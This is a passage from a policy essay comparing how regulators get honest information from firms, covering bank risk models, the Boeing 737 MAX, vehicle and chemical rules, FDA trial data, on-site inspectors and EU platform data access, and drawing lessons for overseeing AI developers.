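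Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the method seems to have been subtle. The error was concentrated in new loans. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. Bank staff may have left out unflattering information that is hard to document, such as doubts about a firm's managers, when they entered data into an approved model.

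Banks may also have underestimated risk without meaning to. If every bank's model makes random errors, the bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm will offer it the best terms and win the loan, so the risk estimates on banks' books will be too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but a bank that truly thought a borrower unusually safe would have had little reason to charge it a higher interest rate.

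Some banks had permission to estimate how much they would lose in a default as well as how likely a default was. With this extra freedom, their risk weights were lower and their losses higher, so supervisors do not seem to have caused the errors by tying banks to rigid models.

### Loan syndicates and trading desks

American data allow a similar comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They used the median risk estimate for each loan as a benchmark and checked which banks' estimates tended to fall below it.

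The banks with the least capital understated their risk the most. The gap between the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at other times, so it does not merely reflect some banks being bolder than others. The gap was also wider for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about whom outsiders know less. This weakens the argument from superior knowledge, because banks understated risk most where their private information mattered most.

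The estimates of thinly capitalised banks also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. These banks apparently priced loans using information that was missing from their reports.

In the German study, banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers, while in the American study they did so most for riskier ones. Both papers attribute their result to the shape of the capital formula. A small cut in the risk estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, but saving the same amount on a risky one takes a bigger cut. The studies measured the shortfall in the estimates differently, which may explain some of the conflict. But the capital formula is used to explain opposite findings, so that explanation deserves less weight than the comparisons between banks.

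Honest disagreement between lenders is also common. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link differences in estimates for the same loan to banks' models and private information as well as to their incentives, so a single low estimate does not prove that a bank was dishonest.

A bank's bad estimate of its trading losses shows up almost at once, not after years as with loan defaults. Under the Basel rules, a bank states an amount that its daily trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the amount is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54 a quarter, close to the expected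 rate, but the rate rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 during 2007–2009.

When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing in the sample, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the banks' figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them.

To test whether struggling banks simply had bad models, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the threshold for a penalty. A bank with up to four breaches in a year pays nothing extra. A fifth breach raises its capital requirement and compliance costs, and once it has paid most of those costs, it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. It is hard to see why a model would suddenly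 get worse at that point.

The penalty is weak. The capital requirement is the stated loss figure, calculated for a ten-day period, times a multiplier that starts at 3 and rises to 4 after ten breaches. Suppose the accurate figure is €100 million, which requires €300 million of capital. A bank that reports €70 million needs €210 million, and even if it is caught and gets the maximum multiplier, it needs only €280 million. On the formula alone, understating the figure by more than a quarter lowers the requirement whatever the chance of detection. In practice the incentive to understate is weaker, because supervisors can also make a bank fix its model and a higher multiplier can add a lot of capital. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that in 2025 the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more after a burst of breaches.

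### The case for keeping the models

Defenders of internal models can cite the table of risk weights. A flat rule requires €8 million in capital whether the borrower has a 0.10% or a 5% chance of default. The models require €2.4 million for the safer borrower and €12 million for the riskier one, which matches the difference in risk much more closely and removes the reward for picking the riskier borrower.

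The German data support this defence. Estimates under the new system were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, even though they were too low overall. Banks also increased lending most to the firms they rated as safe, as regulators had hoped, although the estimates for those firms were the least accurate. Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the reform did more good than harm. In the delegation model, a moderately biased estimate can still be better than a rule that doesn't use the bank's knowledge.

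Regulators kept the models but limited what banks could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these rules, agreed on an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030.

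If the standard method requires a bank to hold €8 million of capital against €100 million of loans to companies, the floor is €5.8 million.

| Borrowers' true chance of default | Reported chance | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | 0.50% | €5.6 million | €5.8 million |
| 0.50% | 0.25% | €4.0 million | €5.8 million |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | €2.4 million | €5.8 million |
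| Half 0.10%, half 2.00% | Same | €5.8 million | €5.8 million |

The second bank no longer gains by understating its risks. But the third bank, which is honest and has very safe borrowers, has to hold more than twice as much capital as its risks call for. The floor applies to a bank's total, so the fourth bank, with a mixed portfolio, is unaffected and can still hold less capital against its safer loans. A bank whose capital requirement is well above the floor can still gain by understating its risks until the requirement falls to the floor. The floor, like the ceiling on an agent's choices in Holmström's theory, limits the damage from bias without requiring proof that a particular estimate was dishonest.

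### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, known at Boeing as authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they check whether a system meets the rules.

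Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

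*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes several internal warnings at Boeing. It draws on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share those documents.

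In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to this. In 2015 and 2016 representatives asked whether one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to activate wrongly, and whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns, which never reached the FAA.

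In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid a simulator training requirement. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

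Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but that knowledge was scattered among people at the company. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. A firm's superior knowledge helps only if it reaches whoever makes the decision, and Teal lacked the facts that mattered to his.

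The FAA had failures of its own. Its offices communicated poorly with one another, its staff asked too few questions, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers on other safety matters after Boeing objected. Staff from only one party wrote the report, but much of it is based on Boeing's own emails and test records.

### A duty to disclose, with delegation kept

The House investigators found that some failures to tell the FAA had broken no rule, and concluded that this was a strong reason to require disclosure. Congress added a disclosure requirement in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A company seeking or holding approval for a large airliner must now give the FAA safety-critical information about the aircraft.

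The act's definition of that information resembles a list of what went wrong with MCAS. It covers any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system works and how it can fail. It also covers any failure the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and any handling problem the company needs software to correct. The duty continues as the company changes the design or learns something new. A company that knowingly violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the Southwest contract.

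Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to company staff, but the FAA must now approve the people who do it, and managers who interfere with them risk penalties. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating certain findings on critical systems. It can widen or narrow what it delegates. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them every other week.

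A manufacturer can influence a safety test even when the regulator runs it. When the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Cars and factories

Since the late 1960s, American carmakers have certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no government approval before selling them. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

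American carmakers certify their own cars, but they must also report problems to the government. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, buys new cars and tests them against the standards. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it, and then has to notify owners and fix the cars for free. After tyre failures killed more than 200 people, mostly in Ford Explorers, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to regular reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints. Since 2021 NHTSA has also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Cruise broke that order when it left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

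In 2015 the NHTSA researcher Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies, especially seat belts, had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960. Federal standards had required many of these technologies. This shows that safety standards can achieve a great deal without approval in advance, though not that self-certification works better than Europe's system.

The weak point has been defect reporting. People at General Motors knew for about a decade that some of its ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company didn't begin its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and crash data but missed the pattern. General Motors paid NHTSA $35 million for reporting late, the most the law then allowed, and later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

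The most careful evidence that self-policing can work comes from American environmental law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived the punitive part of a fine for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short tested whether firms that used the scheme deserved the lighter treatment. Regulators later inspected these firms less often, yet the firms' compliance and environmental performance improved.

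In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel showed that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) looked at American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if they and their competitors faced heavy inspection. Sites were less likely to keep it if they had poor records or had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

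### Why some firms were more honest, and how AI compares

The difference seems to depend more on what a firm gains from a favourable answer than on how quickly the truth comes out. Errors on the trading desks showed up within days, yet banks still understated their risks because the penalty was too small. A low default estimate freed up capital at once, and playing down MCAS protected Boeing's sales. The environmental scheme, by contrast, rewards firms for reporting bad news, which works because regulators inspect often enough to make concealment risky.

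Outsiders also need something they can measure without the firm's help. NHTSA can buy a car and crash it, and an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions. But nobody could tell from a single loan whether its chance of default was 0.25% or 0.50%, and the FAA could not evaluate a simulator result it had never seen. Bank supervisors had plenty of access but examined models one at a time, while Behn and colleagues could pool about 238,000 yearly loan records.

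The bank models are probably the closest match to a developer's assessment of a dangerous capability. A low default estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, and under a frontier AI framework, a low enough test result can spare the developer expensive safeguards or a delay. The AI case is harder for two reasons. AI developers write their own thresholds, whereas the Basel Committee wrote the banks' capital formula. Outsiders can also compare banks' estimates with the loans that default each year, but they cannot wait for a series of AI catastrophes to learn which developers underestimated the risk.

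Plosser and Santos's method might still work for AI. A regulator could have several developers run their usual tests on the same open-weight model and see whose results were consistently more reassuring than the others'. A developer that knew about the comparison might test more carefully than usual, so the regulator would also need to check that the developer used the same procedure on its own models.

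After the early safety work on the 737 MAX, Boeing made the software more powerful and did not redo the analysis of how it could fail. AI developers likewise keep changing a model after its first tests, by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Knowledge can be scattered within an AI company too, so the executive who approves a release may never have heard about a worrying test. But Boeing needed the FAA's approval and its representatives had a formal duty to the agency, whereas most AI developers need no such approval and their testers answer only to the company.

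Cars offer a more hopeful comparison for AI products that the public can use. Anyone can buy access to a hosted model and test it, and the developer can withdraw or change it much faster than a carmaker can recall a million vehicles. The comparison does not hold for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded, or for systems that developers use only internally, because outsiders cannot buy them. AI also has few agreed standards as definite as a crash test. Self-certification against a public, repeatable test requires much less trust than letting a developer decide both what to measure and what counts as safe.

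The environmental scheme fits best where an AI developer can identify and correct a violation, such as a security lapse or an unreported incident. It is less useful for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release, because that is a judgement about the future and there may be no violation to disclose.

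## How regulators obtain data that firms hold

Firms may withhold evidence from regulators, as Boeing did. Regulators have several ways to get it, such as blocking sales until the firm provides the data or placing an inspector on site. These methods differ in what the firm hands over, who analyses it and what the firm loses by refusing.

### No data, no market

The EU blocks sales of chemicals until it has data on them. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, is titled "No data, no market". With some exceptions, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it by sending the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on what the substance is, how people use it and what studies show about its dangers.

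The larger the quantity, the more data the company needs. It must provide a basic list of data at 1 tonne a year and a longer one at 10 tonnes. It must also propose more demanding tests at 100 tonnes and further ones at 1,000 tonnes. A company whose output passes a threshold must immediately tell ECHA what further information the company needs. A company that lacks the required data cannot register, so staying ignorant does not help it. It may fill some gaps without new tests, for example with results from similar substances, if it can justify doing so.

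Substances used for research and development can be exempt from registration for five years, or longer with permission. The company still has to tell the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) what the substance is, how much it expects to make and which customers will get it. ECHA can require that only those customers' staff handle it. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would notify a regulator of systems they use only internally, without having to provide a full set of tests.

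*Chemical Reaction*, an American report on REACH's early days, said the law would cover about 30,000 chemicals. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* says REACH has produced the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history.

The quality of the data is much less impressive. ECHA receives summaries of studies, while the full reports usually stay with the companies. Before it registers a substance, it checks that the dossier is complete but does not judge how good the data are. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) examined dossiers for substances made in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, looking mainly at eight kinds of health and environmental data. At least 24% of the entries broke the rules, and another 31% needed more investigation to determine whether they did.

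According to *Give bite to REACH*, by the campaign group ClientEarth, a much higher share of dossiers, 93% of those ECHA had checked at the last count, lacked vital data. ECHA prioritises certain kinds of dossier, so this is not a random sample. ClientEarth's figure is also for whole dossiers, whereas the earlier one is for individual entries. If each of eight entries in a dossier has a 24% chance of being deficient, and the faults are independent, 89% of dossiers will contain at least one deficient entry. Faults probably cluster in careless companies' dossiers, which would lower that share, but both figures could still be roughly right.

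ECHA originally had to check only 5% of dossiers for compliance. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20%, with a deadline of 2023 for substances made in larger quantities and 2027 for the rest. But a company that leaves out a test mostly risks an order to supply it later. Suppose a test costs €300,000 and there is a one-in-five chance that ECHA will notice the gap and demand the test. Leaving it out then saves the company €240,000 on average, and the company can sell the substance in the meantime. National authorities can also impose penalties, and inspectors can stop goods at the border. EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports one project with 2,603 targeted import checks. But a presentation by ECHA quotes an official review that found "a lack of incentives for registrants to update their files", although the law requires them to.

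Some gaps in the data are legal. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* covers more than 20,000 registered substances, only 19% of which had data on every area of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only short-term exposure, allergic reactions and damage to genetic material. The rules require less data for smaller quantities because they use tonnage as a rough measure of how much people are exposed to a substance, but it is a poor measure for something made in small amounts that people put on their skin every day.

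Regulators' powers to obtain data are also weak for products already on sale. When Britain set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, it let companies carry over existing registrations under transitional rules. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore checks only dossiers for substances that were not registered in the EU before 2021. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records 13 completed checks that year, six of which led to draft decisions against the registrant's dossier.

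### The US chemicals law before and after 2016

The United States gave existing products a much bigger exemption. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without new data. To make a company test one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it, and then issue a full regulation. The agency therefore often needed data on a chemical before it could require a company to produce more. In 2005 Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

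The law was little better at producing data on new chemicals. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production but did not have to run any tests first. The same 2005 audit reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. A company that tested a new chemical and found a problem had to hand over the result, while one that had not tested could simply say so. Economists warn that a duty to disclose discourages testing under this kind of arrangement.

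Companies did not reliably hand over the studies they had. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes a five-year amnesty in which the EPA waived penalties for companies that came forward with studies they should already have reported. Companies submitted 11,000 of them. Some blamed ambiguous rules for the delay, and they may have been partly right. But the threat of a severe fine, up to $25,000 a day for each violation, had not made them submit the studies earlier. The EPA could see when a company failed to reply to a request, but it could rarely tell whether a reply was complete.

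Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must rule on the safety of every new chemical before production starts. The law still has no standard list of data required for every chemical, so the EPA has to decide what it needs for each one and defend that decision if the company sues. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an order to study how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects birds' reproduction, because the agency had not properly justified the test. Under REACH, by contrast, the company would have to explain why a required study was unnecessary.

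### Every trial and every patient

An accurate summary can still mislead if the firm chose which results to include. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this problem better than most regulators. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the agency its plan for the trial, so the agency knows about the trial and which outcome the company intended to measure. When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses.

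*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, shows how much a reader without the FDA's access to trial data can miss. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the medical journals.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
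|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials that a reader could find in the journals, 48 (94%) looked positive, while in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. The published results also made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger than it was. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, so selection exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them, but the effect on readers was the same.

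An AI developer could produce the same distortion by running many versions of a dangerous-capability test and reporting only the most reassuring ones. An assessor who received full logs of the reported versions would learn nothing about the others. The FDA avoids this problem because it has a list of trials made before anyone knew the results. A duty to log AI safety tests at the start would provide a similar list.

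Regulators can also use data on individual patients to find dangers that no company could have found alone. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The data belonged to several competing firms, and each trial was too small to settle whether the drugs increased suicidal thinking or behaviour. The FDA had outside experts reclassify possible suicidal behaviour without knowing which patients had taken a drug. Suicidal thinking or behaviour occurred in about 4% of patients on a drug and 2% of those on placebo, and no patient died by suicide. The agency then required its strongest type of warning on the drugs' labels.

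The FDA's method is expensive. Companies pay more than $4 million in fees for each application that includes clinical data, and the agency needs many specialists. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses and detailed reports. In September 2022 it began a pilot with about ten applications to find out whether analysing patient-level data in-house would improve its decisions enough to justify the extra staff and computing.

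A company that refuses to supply data cannot sell its drug, so companies rarely refuse outright. The greater danger is that they leave something out. Eli Lilly did not tell the FDA about deaths abroad among people taking its arthritis drug Oraflex. According to Coglianese and colleagues, the drug had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it. Even reanalysing every American trial would not have revealed the foreign deaths to the FDA.

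The antidepressant study also shows that telling a regulator is different from telling the public. The FDA knew about the unfavourable trials when it approved the drugs, but doctors who relied on journals did not. Publication has since improved. When Turner and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, they found that journals had accurately reported nearly half of the unfavourable trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs.

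### Inspectors who work on the site

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what the firm should send. An inspector on the premises can notice things nobody thought to ask for.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Operators must give them office space and the same immediate access to the site that employees have. The inspectors watch work in the control room, read the plant's records of faults and talk to staff. Coglianese and colleagues note that NRC rules forbid plants to punish workers who report violations, and bar settlements of employment disputes that would stop a worker from talking to the agency.

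Government examiners similarly oversee large American banks, with each team working on a single bank all year. The examiners can demand any record and question any employee. Obstructing them is a crime, and regulators can restrict a bank's business or, in extreme cases, close it.

JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in London, although about 65 examiners from one agency alone worked at the bank. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the trading unit had broken its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of that year. The bank had left important information about the unit out of its reports, and the examiners had not followed up when some regular reports stopped arriving.

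Nuclear inspectors have also missed serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only an inner lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant throughout the years in which the hole grew. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about the lid's condition, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

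A regulator can also find problems and fail to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as its peers had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems.

These cases justify modest expectations of inspectors more than they justify doing without them, because nobody keeps a comparable record of the disasters that inspectors prevented. For AI, on-site access matters most where there is no product that outsiders can buy and test. An inspector inside a company could learn that staff had begun using a new system, or that a monitoring tool had stopped working, before any report was due.

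### Reports that the regulator orders and the firm pays for

Permanent inspection requires a large staff. Britain's financial regulators can instead order a one-off investigation under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority sets the questions, and an outside expert, legally termed a "skilled person", answers them. The expert usually comes from an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulated firm may hire the expert with the regulator's approval, and since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the expert itself. The regulated firm pays in either case.

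The firm and its contractors must give the expert access to their records and staff. A firm that refuses risks enforcement action and, ultimately, losing its permission to do business. The regulator gets specialist skills it could not afford to keep in-house. This would be useful in AI, where people who can test frontier models are scarce and well paid. The regulator also sets the scope, so a firm cannot limit the review to the systems that reflect best on it.

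The weaknesses of outside expert reviews are delay, secrecy and the expert's possible interest in future work from the same industry. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority ordered a review of how a unit of Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial trouble. The consultants' report, delivered in September 2016, found widespread inappropriate treatment, but the authority published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full text in February 2018. Later that year the authority announced that it could not punish the bank's managers, largely because most commercial lending of this kind fell outside its powers.

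### Access for outside researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets both regulators and researchers outside government seek data from firms. The act covers online services of all sizes, but this article applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data to check whether these firms obey the law. Researchers can propose their own questions about systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to the mental health of minors, and apply for data to study them.

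A researcher applies to a national regulator, most often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The regulator decides who gets access, so a platform cannot restrict its data to researchers it favours.

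This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A simpler duty to let qualifying researchers collect data that any user can see had applied since 2023. Enforcing even this duty has been slow. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give researchers data on the German election campaign. In May, after the vote, the court rejected the application because it lacked urgency.

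In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request public data, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable material. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to data. X challenged the fine in court in February 2026. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but a platform that expects years of litigation may still find delay worthwhile.

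Giving outside researchers access to firms' data lets more people look for problems, and it costs the regulator far less than doing the research itself. This approach suits questions that many teams can usefully study, such as how chatbots affect their users, but it is less suitable for questions about weapons, because each additional team with the data could leak it.

### How regulators get firms to talk

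Formal powers work best when a regulator already knows what to ask. In the 1990s the FDA wanted to show that tobacco companies controlled the amount of nicotine in cigarettes, but it had no general power to subpoena them. Its chemists ran hundreds of tests and found nothing useful. The agency eventually got its evidence from patent applications, in which the companies had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine, and from current and former employees it tracked down who could explain those methods. The Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had no authority to regulate tobacco.

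Coglianese and colleagues use this case and others to explain how regulators get information that an industry withholds. Companies in the same industry often share an interest in keeping quiet, because what one reveals may lead to rules for all of them. The payoffs below, from their example, are for two firms deciding whether to share information.

| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reveals |
|---|---|---|
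| Firm A stays silent | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| Firm A reveals | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Both firms do best if both stay silent, but a firm that stays silent while the other talks gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other firm will talk. The expected payoff is 10(1 − p) from staying silent and 8(1 − p) + 6p from talking. Talking is the better choice once p exceeds 25%, so a regulator can obtain information just by making each firm doubt that the other will stay silent.

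Sometimes one firm gains from revealing what it knows whatever the other does. Suppose firm B would get 11 by revealing alone, perhaps because it could meet a new rule more cheaply than its rival. B will then reveal, and A, expecting this, will do the same. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson broke with the others and announced that it would stop using them, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier and used the chemicals in only a small part of its range.

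If no firm has such an advantage, the regulator may be able to create one. A firm that would get 9 as the only one to talk needs just 2 more to make talking its best choice in every case. The regulator might offer lighter inspections, public recognition or an amnesty. It also has to protect its sources, since other firms may punish a firm that talks. A former executive at a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors had tried to delay his company's new construction after the company cooperated with regulators.

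Some advise regulators to look for a willing source before issuing a subpoena, if time allows. A company under compulsion answers only what it is asked, while a cooperative one may explain what the answer means and suggest what to ask next. Voluntary requests can work well when little is at stake. In 2000 the EPA surveyed about 1,800 water systems on their condition and costs, and 69% replied. The response rate was 90% among the small systems, which consultants visited in person.

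A firm that talks informally with a regulator may be steering it towards a rule that hurts the firm's rivals, and the public cannot easily see what passed between them. Coglianese and colleagues accept some secrecy in exchange for better information, because open hearings mostly attract the information that firms want to give. They cite a study of 16 proposed rules that agencies changed before adoption. New facts from public comments had substantially influenced only one, while informal political processes accounted for 14. This suggests that open procedures may contribute little, but it is not evidence that private conversations make rules better informed, because "informal political processes" can include lobbying.

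Regulators could use competition between AI developers to obtain safety data, since a few companies lead the field and their safety practices differ. A developer that has found an inexpensive safeguard against misuse may volunteer that it works, because a rule requiring it would cost competitors more. The regulator should treat this as a lead and ask for the test logs, because a company's claims about its own or its rivals' safety practices are hard to check.

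### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who asks | What the firm provides | Who analyses it | Cost of refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | ECHA | Study summaries, by tonnage | ECHA, for a share of dossiers | No sales | Poor dossiers stay on the market |
| US chemical test orders | EPA | Results of the tests ordered | EPA | Daily fines | Agency must justify each order |
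| Drug approval | FDA | Trial plans and patient data | FDA statisticians | No sales | Omissions are hard to detect |
| On-site inspection | NRC, bank supervisors | Access to premises, records and staff | Inspectors | Fines, restrictions, loss of licence | Inspectors miss warnings or act late |
| Section 166 review | UK financial regulators | Access for an outside expert | The expert, at the firm's cost | Enforcement action | Slow and often secret |
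| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers, through a regulator | Platform data | Researchers | Up to 6% of turnover | Delay and obstruction |
| Informal contact | Regulator's staff | Whatever the source chooses | Regulator's staff | No formal penalty | Self-serving information |

Nearly all firms supply data under the two methods that block sales, because being refused permission hurts the firm more than the regulator. The two methods differ mainly in how detailed the data is and how thoroughly the regulator checks it. The FDA asks for trial plans and patient records and employs people to analyse them, while ECHA asks for summaries and examines a minority of them closely. Most AI developers can release a model without permission, so a regulator that wants their data has to rely on the threats in the lower rows.

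Regulators seem to demand more information, and do more of the auditing themselves, where the dangers are greater. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU that covers online platforms. It ranks them by "criticality", which is high when accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking a firm's claims is costly and the information is sensitive. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. The paper's estimates of American regulators' auditing staff and access to information show the same pattern.

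| What the regulator audits | Staff | Access to firms' information |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,800 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | If it suspects a problem |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | If it suspects a problem |
| Financial securities | 30 | Limited |
| Radio and telecoms devices | Under 30 | Limited |

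In the lower four, private auditors or the firms themselves do most of the checking. A radio transmitter that fails its test is unlikely to kill anyone, and there are too many transmitter models for a government laboratory to examine each one.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the AI tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public supervision could handle more standardised work, including reviews of company governance and simple benchmark tests. They estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power, based on staff numbers scaled to the American generative AI industry of 2024, which was worth about $25 billion.

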